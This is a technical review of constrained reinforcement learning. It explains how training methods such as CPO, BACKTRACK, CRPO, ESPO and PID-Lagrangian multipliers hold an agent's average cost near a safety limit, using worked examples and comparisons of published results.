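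Fan and colleagues show that the boundary result still holds for a restricted class of policies if that class can achieve the best allowed reward. Large neural networks should come close to achieving it. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state. The total error in visit frequencies is then at most ε/(1 − γ). This error vanishes as the network becomes more flexible, but with γ = 0.99 it may be as large as 100ε.

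Finally, training may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, such as the cautious policy in the two-junction example. If the robot starts turning right occasionally at the first junction, it still almost always turns left at the second and reaches the dead end, so its reward falls. Turning right at the first junction raises the reward only if the robot also turns right more than a third of the time at the second. A training method that improves the policy in small steps can therefore leave the robot at a cost of 0, even though the best allowed policy has a cost of 25 and twice the reward.

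Fan and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent inside the limit can turn unused budget into reward with a small step: the reward and cost gradients must be positively aligned, meaning that g_r · g_c is above 0. A step along the cost gradient that uses a fraction β of the unused budget then raises reward by about

β |δ| (g_r · g_c) / ‖g_c‖²,

where δ is the residual and ‖g_c‖ is the length of the cost gradient. The formula is an approximation for small steps, but if the gradients change smoothly, a small enough β always gives a real increase in reward and keeps the policy inside the limit.

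At p = q = 0.5 in the two-junction example, the reward gradient is (0.5, 1.5) and the cost gradient is (25, 25), so the exchange rate (g_r · g_c)/‖g_c‖² is 0.04 reward per unit of cost. The policy has 12.5 units of unused budget. Using a tenth of it should add about 0.05 to the reward, and the exact gain is 0.052. At p = q = 0.1, the policy has almost its whole budget left, but the rate is −0.04, so using more of it by moving along the cost gradient would reduce the reward.

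### What the theorem cannot explain

An average cost near the limit is therefore not by itself a sign of faulty training. The policy with the highest reward subject to J_c ≤ d usually has an average cost of d. A designer who would prefer a lower cost has specified the wrong problem.

An average cost near the limit is also not a sign of a good policy. In the two-junction example, a robot that always turns right at the first junction and turns right half the time at the second has a cost of exactly 25. Its reward is 1.5, below the best allowed reward of 2, because half its episodes end in the dead end. IPO's results on Hopper are a real example of this.

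The theorem does not explain why agents stay just above the limit. The best allowed policy never has a cost above the limit, but 20 of the 54 average costs from Belouadah and colleagues exceed it. The prospect of more reward can explain why training raises a policy's cost to the limit, and even past it, but not why the cost then stays close to 25 instead of continuing to rise. That must depend on how the training method responds to violations, though some of the excess may be measurement noise.

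Agents that stop well inside the limit also need a separate explanation. On Hopper, CSPO earned the most reward of the six methods compared earlier, while its agents stayed far inside the limit. If the theorem's conditions hold on that task, a better policy exists at the limit and none of the six methods found it. If they don't hold, the policy with the highest possible reward may cost less than 25, in which case the limit doesn't affect which policy is best. We can't determine which is true from the final rewards and costs alone.

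## Does backtracking explain the pattern?

If extra cost brings extra reward, training pushes a policy's cost up towards the limit, and something has to stop it from going over. CPO and a related method, SDDPG, have an update that should keep cost within the limit, and an emergency step for when that update fails. In a workshop paper from November 2020, Sikchi and colleagues argued that cost stays within the limit mostly because of the emergency step.

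### How CPO updates a policy

Each round of CPO begins with a batch of episodes under the current policy, π_k. Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 or 100,000 steps per batch. From these episodes, the training program estimates the policy's average cost and the two gradients, g_r and g_c. It then looks for the change in parameters, x, that solves a small local problem:

maximise g_r · x

subject to J_c(π_k) + g_c · x ≤ d

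and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ_KL.

The first condition, the linearised cost constraint, requires that the present cost plus the predicted change not exceed the limit. The second, the trust region, limits the approximate Kullback–Leibler divergence that one update may cause to δ_KL (unrelated to the residual δ). The matrix H is used to calculate this divergence from the change in parameters. Achiam and colleagues set δ_KL to 0.01.

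The local problem approximates cost as linear and divergence as quadratic, so its solution may violate the actual limits on them. CPO therefore ends each round with a backtracking line search, which shrinks the proposed update until it passes a check on estimated cost and divergence. Sikchi and colleagues meant something different by "backtracking". The line search also reuses the batch that produced the update, so it cannot detect errors in that batch.

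A policy slightly over the limit needs no special treatment. The local problem simply requires an update that brings predicted cost back to d, and among those updates it selects the one with the most reward. But the largest reduction in predicted cost that the trust region allows is

R = √(2δ_KL · g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c).

If J_c(π_k) − d is greater than R, the local problem has no solution, and CPO makes a recovery step instead:

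θ* = θ_k − √(2δ_KL / (g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c)) · H⁻¹g_c,

where θ_k stands for the current parameters and θ* for the proposed new ones. This step lowers predicted cost by exactly R and ignores reward. A line search follows it as well.

### A guarantee too loose to matter

Achiam and colleagues proved that if the current policy is π_k and the update solves the original trust-region problem exactly, the next policy's cost satisfies

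J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ_KL) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With their settings of γ = 0.995 and δ_KL = 0.01, the second term is about 5,630ε.

If ε is 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 563. But if cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 1/(1 − γ), which is 200, so every policy satisfies the bound. If ε stayed at 0.1, keeping the possible excess below 1 would require a trust region more than 300,000 times smaller. In practice ε would shrink along with the updates, but training would still be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit in theory, but rejected it because its steps might be too small.

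The bound covers only the error that arises because the new policy visits different states from the old one. The practical version of CPO adds other errors because it estimates everything from a finite batch, uses a linear approximation of cost, and approximates H⁻¹, since computing it exactly for a large network takes too much computation. Achiam and colleagues found that when they did not discount their estimates of each action's effect on cost, CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient on the ant and the humanoid and took unsafe steps. Such an overestimate can make a correction look large enough to bring the policy back within the limit when it is actually too small.

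Yet CPO came close to the limit in the paper's experiments, even without the safety factor. The worst-case bound cannot explain that accuracy. Either the local predictions were usually much better than the worst case, or the recovery step corrected their errors.

### SDDPG's allowance for each state

SDDPG comes from Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. It starts from a safe baseline policy π_B and divides the unused budget into an allowance for each state. With the same allowance in every state, this is

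ε̂ = (1 − γ)(d − J_c(π_B)).

A constant amount ε̂ per step has a discounted total of ε̂/(1 − γ), so multiplying the budget by 1 − γ converts it to a per-step allowance. If the discounted limit is 2.5, the baseline's discounted cost is 2.0 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 per step.

The new policy π must then satisfy, in every state s,

Σ_a [π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)] Q_c(s, a) ≤ ε̂,

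where Q_c(s, a) is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following the baseline afterwards. In other words, switching to the new policy for one action may add at most 0.005 to expected future cost, wherever the robot happens to be. Because the condition applies in every state, it holds whichever states the new policy visits. The extra cost therefore adds up to at most 0.5, and the new policy's total stays within 2.5. The name of the approach comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will stay within safe bounds.

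In training, the baseline is the previous policy, and the program recomputes the allowance at every update. As the cost approaches the limit, the allowance shrinks towards zero. If the previous policy is over the limit, the allowance is negative and the proof no longer applies, because it assumes a safe baseline.

A simulated robot can be in infinitely many states, so no program can check the condition in all of them. Chow and colleagues replaced it with an average over the states in a sample of episodes. This loses the protection just described, because the average can stay within the allowance despite a large increase in a few states, and the new policy may visit the dangerous states more often than the old one did. They showed that with a constant allowance the averaged condition is the same as CPO's linearised constraint. Near the limit, SDDPG and CPO therefore restrict their updates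 in much the same way, although SDDPG can also learn from stored experience.

SDDPG has an emergency step too:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α_s g_c,

where α_s sets the step size. A large α_s brings the policy back quickly but may push its cost far below the limit. Chow and colleagues described this safeguard as applying as soon as the policy is unsafe, whereas CPO makes a recovery step only when the local problem has no solution.

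The SDDPG paper treated the safeguard as one of several options to switch on or off while tuning each method. It reports the best settings without saying which of them included the safeguard, so its results can't show how much SDDPG depends on it. On simulated locomotion and collection tasks, with ten runs per method, cost quickly settled below the limit. On a harder task, in which a robot had to cross an office building with little collision impact, every method tested finished above the limit. The paper attributes this to errors in the learned estimates, randomness in the task, and a limit that was too strict.

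### Backtracking without a constrained update

Sikchi and colleagues concluded that CPO and SDDPG "rely mostly on backtracking to ensure safety rather than safe projection". Safe projection is the constrained update, which is supposed to choose a new policy from among the safe ones.

BACKTRACK, a method with no constrained update, was built to test this claim. If the current policy is within the limit, BACKTRACK takes a step to increase reward, regardless of cost. If the policy is over the limit, it takes a step to reduce cost, regardless of reward. If BACKTRACK behaves like CPO, CPO's constrained update may not be contributing much.

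After a violation, BACKTRACK takes a cost-reducing step from the most recent policy, which is the unsafe one, to produce a new policy. It does not reload a saved safe policy, although its name suggests that. The new policy may still be unsafe, so further steps may be needed. These steps do not retrace the path the policy took out of the safe region, because the direction that lowers cost fastest is usually not the reverse of the direction that raised reward.

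A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ_KL is 0.01, so an update can have a length of at most 0.141. Let the reward gradient be (3, 4) and the cost gradient (100, 0), and suppose that both gradients stay the same everywhere. One step can then lower cost by at most 14.1, and a step along the reward gradient raises it by 8.5. With a limit of 25, and the same trust region for both methods, the next update gives:

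| Current cost | Next cost, CPO | Change in reward, CPO | Next cost, BACKTRACK | Change in reward, BACKTRACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | +0.71 | 18.5 | +0.71 |
| 20 | 25.0 | +0.68 | 28.5 | +0.71 |
| 31 | 25.0 | +0.33 | 16.9 | −0.42 |
| 45 | 30.9 | −0.42 | 30.9 | −0.42 |

The methods behave the same way when the policy is far above or below the limit. Near the limit, CPO moves to a cost of exactly 25 and can stay there while reward continues to rise. BACKTRACK overshoots the limit and then overcorrects.

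CPO's constrained update can itself bring an agent to the cost limit of 25. If its predictions were accurate, an agent that started within the limit would reach it and never need a recovery step. Many recovery steps in a run are therefore a sign that the predictions are poor, but settling near the limit is not, because both the constrained update and the recovery steps produce it.

### What the experiment found

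Sikchi and colleagues compared these methods on twelve Safety Gym tasks, using three seeds, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. Each run began with a safe policy, so the violations arose during training. They also tested their own method, LBPO, which adds a barrier to the per-state approach to discourage updates that use up the allowance.

Their main measure was the share of policies during training whose average cost exceeded the limit. Averaged over the eight tasks with the Point and Car robots, the results were:

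| Method | How it limits reward updates | Share of unsafe policies |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Linearised cost constraint | 0.55 |
| SDDPG | Allowance per state | 0.49 |
| BACKTRACK | No limit on cost | 0.68 |
| LBPO | Allowance per state, with a barrier | 0.06 |

BACKTRACK had a higher share of unsafe policies than CPO on seven of the eight tasks and earned more reward than CPO on six. Sikchi and colleagues described LBPO's reward as competitive with the other methods', so its low share of unsafe policies did not come from learning to do nothing.

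They also plotted the number of backtracks over 400 updates and described the counts as often comparable across methods. This is the most direct evidence for their hypothesis because it shows what CPO and SDDPG did in training. If the constrained update had worked as intended, CPO would have needed far fewer of these cost-only steps than a method with no constrained update.

The share of unsafe policies caps the number of recovery steps, since CPO can need one only when its policy is over the limit. At a share of 0.55, CPO would take at most 220 recovery steps in 400 updates, while BACKTRACK, at 0.68, would take about 272 cost-only steps. CPO's count could therefore reach about four-fifths of BACKTRACK's on average, but it would be lower if the constrained update corrected some of the violations. Even at the maximum, the other 180 CPO updates would be ordinary constrained ones, so "mostly"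 can describe how CPO corrects violations but not its updates as a whole.

### Does it follow that backtracking is the cause?

BACKTRACK shows that a cost-only step can keep an agent from drifting further and further over the limit, even without a constrained update. Backtracking could therefore explain CPO's behaviour, but this does not establish that it does, because different mechanisms can have similar results, as in the example above.

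The comparison between BACKTRACK and CPO suggests that CPO's constrained update had some effect. After every violation, however small, BACKTRACK devotes the whole of the next update to reducing cost, whereas CPO does so only when the local problem has no solution. Yet BACKTRACK's policies were unsafe more often than CPO's. The most likely reason is that its unconstrained reward updates crossed the limit more often or by a larger margin.

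Restricting the reward updates went with a modest fall in the share of unsafe policies, from 0.68 to 0.55, which still left CPO over the limit for more than half of training. This fall could be partly luck. If each method were equally likely to have the higher share on any task, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The eight tasks share robots and layouts, so they provide less evidence than eight independent tests would. Three seeds per task are also few, as the unstable intervals in *CRAX* illustrate.

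BACKTRACK's higher reward on six tasks is not evidence that it finds better policies at the same cost. A split of six to two or wider would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time, and some of the extra reward may have come from breaking the limit more often.

The evidence is weaker for SDDPG than for CPO. Sikchi and colleagues used their own implementation of SDDPG, and Chow and colleagues had tested the original on different tasks with different limits, so no published figure shows whether the two implementations perform alike. SDDPG's share of 0.49 could reflect the method itself or how Sikchi and colleagues implemented and tuned it.

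### Half the policies over the limit

The shares also cast some doubt on the idea that these agents settle just inside their limits. If 55 per cent of policies are over the limit, the typical policy during training exceeds it, whether slightly or badly. This is compatible with CPO's 2017 results, because those curves were averages over several runs, and an average can be at the limit while individual policies are above or below it.

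The share of policies that are unsafe does not show how close they are to the limit. A run in which every policy has a cost of 26 has a share of 1 even though it stays close to the limit, while a run that alternates between costs of 0 and 100 has a share of only 0.5. One would also need to know the size of the violations to support the claim that backtracking produces near-satisfaction.

Measurement noise also matters here. If the 400 updates cover the full 20 million steps, each uses about 50 episodes. With the spread between episodes that *SGPC* found on PointGoal, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of a little over 3. A policy whose true cost was exactly at the limit of 25 would then appear unsafe about half the time. The shares for CPO and SDDPG, 0.55 and 0.49, are therefore consistent with constrained updates that hold cost exactly at the limit, but also with cost that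 swings widely around it. Symmetrical noise alone does not explain BACKTRACK's 0.68, which might come from policies that spend several updates above the limit before they recover.

Slow recoveries are common in other methods. Belouadah and colleagues divided CSPO's violations by how sharply cost responded to changes in the policy's parameters. When the response was weak, CSPO took an average of 3.6 epochs to get back within the limit on Ant, 2.3 on Humanoid and 4.2 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5.3, 6.2 and 7.5 when it was strong. A steep cost gradient should make each correction more effective, but it probably also makes the initial violation larger. A high share of unsafe policies can therefore come from a few long violations or many short ones, and only many short ones would be consistent with an agent hovering at the limit.

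### Recovery steps in later methods

No other group seems to have repeated the BACKTRACK comparison or published a rebuttal. The missing half of the experiment would test a method that keeps its constrained update but loses its recovery step. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this. Its method, CPPO, has no learned multiplier and is different from the CPPO-PID in the earlier tables. CPPO first calculates how the probabilities of the sampled actions should change to raise reward within the cost limit, then trains the network to match those probabilities.

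After a violation, CPPO switches to a recovery update that lowers cost while preserving reward where possible. It returns to normal updates only once cost has fallen to a second, lower threshold. Xuan and colleagues trained CPPO with and without this recovery update on PointCircle, the Circle task with the Point robot. CPPO met the limit with the recovery update, but without it, cost rose to 15, well over the limit, and reward was higher.

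This result favours Sikchi and colleagues, because the constrained update alone did not keep the agent within the limit. But it comes from a single task, and CPPO's constrained update differs from CPO's. The recovery update also continues past the limit to the lower threshold, which creates a margin, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the recovery.

The same study also contains evidence that a recovery step is not enough. CPO has one but failed to meet the limit on four tasks, which Xuan and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. Backtracking therefore does not reliably bring CPO's average cost down to the limit.

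*AutoCost* (2023) reports an experiment that set CPO's cost limit below zero, which no policy can satisfy because costs are never negative. Every policy therefore exceeded the limit, so CPO's updates aimed only to reduce cost. CPO had almost no safety violations with a limit of −0.1 and none with a limit of −1, but its reward fell sharply in both cases. Cost-only updates can thus take an agent far below the usual limit if they continue for long enough. If they keep CPO near 25 in ordinary training, it must be because reward updates resume as soon as the policy is back within the limit.

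Other methods keep the recovery step but modify it. *ACPO* (2023), which limits the long-run average cost per step, adds the reward gradient to the recovery update so that the agent loses less reward while bringing its cost back within the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits both average cost and the cost that an episode may exceed only with a small probability. It has a normal update and two kinds of recovery, one for each limit. Its bound on the size of the worst violation applies only to the normal update, so it doesn't cover much of the training if the agent often has to recover.

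Neither design shows how much of its safety comes from recovery. Measuring this for CPO would require running it with and without the recovery step on the same tasks, and recording which kind of update brought the policy back within the limit after each violation. Until then, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Sikchi and colleagues made: backtracking probably does much to limit CPO's violations, but the constrained update also helps and could by itself bring the average cost to the limit.

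## How do training rules hold the average cost near the limit?

CPO's recovery steps are a form of feedback, because each update depends on how the current policy's measured average cost compares with the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) analyse safe reinforcement learning with control theory, the engineering field behind thermostats and autopilots. They treat the cost limit as the setpoint, the value that a controller should maintain. Feedback can keep a quantity's average near the setpoint even if the quantity never settles there. It can hold a bad policy's average cost near the limit as easily as a good policy's.

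### Switching between reward and cost

The simplest feedback rule is the switch that BACKTRACK uses, with a reward step after a policy at or below the limit and a recovery step after one above it. Suppose that each reward step raises average cost by 2, each recovery step lowers it by 3, and the limit is 25. Starting from 23, training produces policies with costs of

23, 25, 27, 24, 26, 23, 25, …

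The five costs in the cycle average exactly 25, but two of the five policies, with costs of 27 and 26, are over the limit. Training may never settle on a policy with a cost of 25.

The share of unsafe policies follows from the sizes of the steps. Let a reward step raise cost by a, let a recovery step lower it by b, and let f be the share of updates that are recovery steps. Over a long run the rises and falls must cancel, because otherwise cost would drift ever further from the limit. So (1 − f)a = fb, which gives

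f = a / (a + b).

Every unsafe policy leads to a recovery step and no safe policy does, so f is also the share of policies over the limit, which is 2/5 in the example. If the steps vary in size, the formula still holds with a and b as the average step sizes. The formula does not include the limit d, so a stricter limit lowers the whole cycle but leaves the share of violations unchanged.

| Rise per reward step | Fall per recovery step | Range of costs | Average cost | Share over the limit |
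|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 23 to 27 | 25.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 25 to 28 | 26.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 23 to 26 | 24.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 15 | 11 to 26 | 18.5 | 6% |

When recovery steps are weaker than reward steps, more than half of the policies are unsafe and the average cost ends up above the limit. BACKTRACK's unsafe share of 0.68 would mean that its reward steps raised cost about 2.1 times as much as its recovery steps lowered it. Very strong recovery steps leave the average cost well below the limit. All of this assumes that reward steps raise cost. If they stop doing so at a cost of 15, training never switches to recovery steps and the policy stays at 15.

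### CRPO and its guarantee

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) made the switch a standalone training method. It takes a reward step if the estimated cost is no more than a small tolerance above the limit, and a recovery step if it is higher. If a task has several cost limits, the recovery step lowers any one of the costs that are too high.

Xu and colleagues proved that CRPO approaches the best allowed policy in tasks with finitely many states and actions. After T updates, with high probability, the returned policy's expected reward is at most about C/√T below the best allowed reward, and its expected cost is at most about C/√T above the limit. The constant C grows with the square root of the number of state–action pairs and with 1/(1 − γ)^1.5. For γ = 0.99, the second factor is 1,000, so it takes a million updates for that factor divided by √T to fall to 1. A similar result covers policies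 built from a two-layer neural network, with an extra error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

The proof needs the tolerance, which shrinks at the same rate as the error. Apart from estimation error, a recovery step happens only when the policy's cost exceeds that of the best allowed policy by at least the tolerance. Each recovery step therefore makes a minimum amount of progress, which limits how many there can be. Either reward steps make up a large share of training, or the policies that receive them are already as good, on average, as the best allowed policy.

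The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that received a reward step. In the example run, these policies have costs of 23, 25 and 24, so the drawn policy is always within the limit and its average cost is 24. A designer who instead stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the last policy has a 40 per cent chance of getting one over the limit.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with two cost limits each. They reported that CRPO tracked the costs "almost exactly to the limit", while a learned-multiplier method tended to over- or under-enforce the limits. They concluded that CRPO explores the boundary sufficiently and so reaches an optimal reward. But tracking the limit is poor evidence about reward, and their curves average ten runs, which could hide cycles in the individual runs.

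### A band instead of a switch

A recovery step uses a whole update to lower cost and may undo some of the reward gained before it. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESPO, which reduces this waste with a band around the limit d, from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺. The band comes from an earlier method called PCRPO. ESPO only lowers cost when the cost is above the band, only raises reward when the cost is below it, and works on both when the cost is inside it.

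ESPO combines the direction that raises reward fastest with the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, it takes a weighted sum of the two. If the angle is larger, the two aims conflict, and ESPO removes from each direction the part that works against the other before combining them.

In the comparison of CPO and BACKTRACK, the reward gradient was (3, 4) and the cost gradient was (100, 0). The direction that lowers cost fastest is (−100, 0), which conflicts with (3, 4) because following it also lowers reward. Removing the conflicting part of each direction changes the reward direction to (0, 4), which raises reward without changing cost, and the cost direction to (−64, 48), which lowers cost without changing reward. For small steps, any mixture of these two directions improves reward, cost or both, and worsens neither.

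ESPO should therefore settle at the lower edge of the band rather than at the limit itself. Inside the band, cost falls whenever the cost direction has any weight, and below the band, reward steps raise it again. If h⁻ is negative, the lower edge is below the limit, which may be why ESPO settled well below the limit on PointGoal in the test by Fan and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, once ESPO's cost is within or below the band, it never rises above the band again. In their experiments, 99.4 per cent of ESPO's updates worked on reward within this relaxed safe region, compared with 35.6 per cent of CRPO's. If CRPO had settled into a steady cycle, its percentage implies that a reward step raised cost, on average, about 1.8 times as much as a recovery step lowered it. Some of the policies counted in ESPO's 99.4 per cent may have exceeded the limit, because the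 upper part of the band is above it. As with CRPO, the convergence proof applies to a randomly drawn policy, but in practice Gu and colleagues keep the last one.

### A multiplier that keeps a running total

Learned-multiplier methods replace the switch with a weight on cost that changes gradually. After measuring the cost of policy π_k, training updates the multiplier by

λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + η(J_c(π_k) − d)]₊,

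where η is a small step size and [x]₊ means that any negative value becomes zero. The policy then moves in the direction g_r − λg_c. At the solution, the multiplier is the price of the limit, but during training it is just a running total of past residuals, scaled by η and clipped at zero.

That is enough to constrain the average cost over a run. Without clipping, the multiplier would change by exactly η times the residual. Clipping can only make the new value larger, so

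λ_{k+1} − λ_k ≥ η(J_c(π_k) − d).

Adding up K such updates and dividing by ηK gives

average residual ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK),

with equality if the multiplier never hits zero and gets clipped. Suppose η is 0.05 and the multiplier rises from 0 to 1 over 500 updates. The average residual is then at most 1/(0.05 × 500), or 0.04. With a limit of 25, the policies in that run have an average cost of at most 25.04, and of exactly 25.04 if clipping never occurs.

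The result follows from arithmetic alone and holds for any policies, even if their costs swing between 5 and 45 or they earn almost no reward. It is informative only if the multiplier stays moderate, which requires the agent to respond to the penalty. If cost were stuck at 35, the multiplier would grow by 0.5 per update and reach 250 after 500 updates, and the bound would correctly give an average residual of 10.

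The same sum works for any stretch of training. If the multiplier changes by only 0.2 over the last 100 updates, the average residual over those updates is again at most 0.04. Belouadah and colleagues summarise the last 100 epochs of each run, so a simple multiplier that had stopped trending would produce a final figure close to 25 almost automatically. (Their interquartile mean drops the extreme values, which loosens the connection.)

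This mechanism can hold the average cost near the limit even when the policy earns little reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), an early example with neural networks, limited the average joint torque of six simulated robots to 25 per cent. Final torque was between 24.0 and 26.7 per cent on five of the robots and 15.2 per cent on the sixth. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the multiplier method ended at 25.2 per cent with a reward of 592, while an agent trained with no penalty ended at 24.6 per cent with a reward of 3,364. The learned multiplier had kept a poor policy at the limit when a far better one was available just inside it, perhaps because high torque early in training drove the multiplier up.

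A multiplier method can settle well below the limit because the multiplier is clipped at zero. Suppose the limit is 25 and cost stays at 15 for 100 updates while the multiplier is zero. Clipping discards all 100 residuals of −10, so the rule does nothing to raise cost back towards 25, and the average falls well below the limit. Cost then rises only if the policy can earn more reward by incurring more of it.

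### Lag and overshoot

Because the multiplier is a running total, it reacts late. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest when the policy no longer needs correcting, and cost keeps falling below the limit.

The effect appears in a small model where the pursuit of reward adds 2 to the cost at every update and the penalty subtracts 4λ, so the cost is steady when λ is 0.5. The limit is 25, η is 0.05, the cost starts at 25, and the multiplier λ starts at 0. The second pair of columns shows the results with an added correction, explained below, that is proportional to the current residual.

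| Update | Cost, running total only | Multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 0.28 | 27.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 0.73 | 27.1 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 26.9 | 1.00 | 25.6 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 0.89 | 24.7 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 0.49 | 24.6 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 21.5 | 0.09 | 24.8 | 0.47 |
| 14 | 25.1 | 0.01 | 25.0 | 0.48 |

When the multiplier depends only on the running total, cost swings between 20.5 and 29.5 in a cycle of 14 updates and averages 25.0. The multiplier peaks three or four updates after cost does, a lag of about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, and identified it as typical of badly tuned integral control, the engineering name for control based on the running total of past errors.

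Slowing the multiplier down does not remove the problem. Tessler and colleagues prove that training eventually produces a feasible policy if the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, but only when every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Many policies may also break the limit before a slow multiplier brings the penalty to full effect, as Stooke and colleagues point out.

Their remedy is PID control, a standard design in engineering, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With Δ_k as the residual of policy π_k, the multiplier becomes

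λ_k = [K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D (J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_{k−1}))₊]₊,

where I_k is the running total of residuals, clipped at zero, and the three constants set the strength of each term. The proportional term reacts to the present residual at once and fades as cost returns to the limit. In the small model, K_P = 0.1 reduces the peak from 29.5 to 27.8, and from the seventh update on, cost stays within 0.5 of the limit. The derivative term adds a penalty while cost is rising, even below the limit, and so slows the approach.

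The integral term causes the oscillations, but it is also needed to bring the average cost to the limit. Holding cost steady in the model requires a multiplier of 0.5. A proportional term alone can supply that only if the residual stays at 5, which means a cost of 30. The integral term uses a running total of the residual, so it can keep the multiplier at 0.5 when the residual is zero.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the ordinary multiplier, and adding a proportional term damped both over a wide range of settings. Raising the integral gain, K_I, also reduced the oscillations, but reward fell at the highest settings. In one run with a high K_I, the multiplier switched between its extremes, so many updates were based almost entirely on reward or almost entirely on cost. With the proportional term, the agent kept learning from reward at every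 update.

Other studies have not always found a benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without. In the benchmark by Belouadah and colleagues, the cost of CPPO-PID's policies kept crossing the limit on every task. PID control can damp the cycle in an idealized model, but in a real training run the measurements are noisy and the relationship between penalty and cost changes as the agent learns.

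### CSPO's extra push after a violation

Belouadah and colleagues deal with the lag differently. CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier update and adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. It starts from a geometric question: what is the smallest change in the parameters that would bring cost back to the limit, if cost changed linearly? The answer is a move against the cost gradient of length

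residual / ‖g_c‖.

CSPO aims for only a fraction α of that move, because noisy gradients make the full correction risky. In terms of the multiplier, the policy update uses

λ + α[J_c − d]₊ / (‖g_c‖² + ε)

in place of λ, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a policy's cost is 31, which is 6 units above the limit, and α is 0.5, so the correction is meant to remove 3 of those units. If the cost gradient has length 100, the parameters need to move by 0.03. If it has length 10, they need to move by 0.3. Scaling the correction this way avoids overshooting when cost is sensitive to the parameters and correcting too little when it is not. An ordinary multiplier's push is proportional to the gradient, so it is strongest where the parameters need to move least. In practice, CSPO also smooths and caps the scaling factor.

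The correction resembles Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, except that it is zero when the cost is at or below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that it therefore leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged and affects only how training reaches them. Consistent with this, CSPO recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian in their experiments.

The bookkeeping bound also applies to CSPO, because its multiplier follows the same rule. CSPO's final average costs of 23.4 to 24.5 on the four navigation tasks and Ant therefore suggest that the multiplier was falling or had reached zero part of the time. Much lower averages, such as 4.8 on Swimmer, suggest this more strongly. One possible reason is that the extra correction reduces much of the cost that the multiplier would otherwise have to reduce, so less excess cost is added to the running total.

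### Averages that no single policy achieves

A run can meet the limit on average although many of its policies do not. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*, trace this to the way many theoretical papers count violations. These papers add up the residuals of all the policies in a run, so a policy with a cost of 20 cancels one with a cost of 30. The alternative, called hard violation, adds up only the positive residuals:

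Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

In the switching example, the residuals −2, 0, 2, −1 and 1 add up to 0, but the hard violation is 3 per cycle. In the model with the lagging multiplier, the residuals again add up to about 0 over 14 updates, while the hard violation is 20. A proof that the ordinary sum stays small does not rule out either kind of cycle.

Some methods for tasks with finitely many states and actions avoid hard violations entirely. Yu and colleagues' version deliberately overestimates cost, which keeps the expected cost of every policy it uses within the limit with high probability. The designer must supply a baseline policy at the start whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. This baseline stays fixed, unlike the one in SDDPG, which changes at every update. The guarantee on reward weakens as the baseline's cost gets closer to the limit, because there is less room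 to explore.

Costs above and below the limit can cancel out even when no single policy is near the limit. In the single-choice task, an agent that fully optimises its policy for each multiplier always takes the risk when λ is below 0.04 and never does when λ is above it. Each risky policy has a cost of 50 and raises the multiplier, and each safe policy has a cost of 0 and lowers it by the same amount, so the agent alternates between them. Over the run, the average cost is 25 and the average reward is 2, the same as for the best allowed policy. But the risky policies have twice the permitted cost, and the safe ones earn half the reward of the best allowed policy.

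Moskovitz and colleagues saw something similar with a neural network. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Training looked stable when averaged over several seeds, but a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it but earned little reward. The final policy depended on when training stopped.

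In multiplier methods, if both the policy and the multiplier follow standard gradient methods, the average of the visit frequencies over training converges to a solution (average-iterate convergence). The policy itself is not guaranteed to converge (last-iterate convergence). Averaging the parameters of the saved networks does not reproduce the average behaviour, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its parameters. A designer could reproduce it by storing all the policies and picking one at random before each episode, but many episodes would then run under policies that break the limit.

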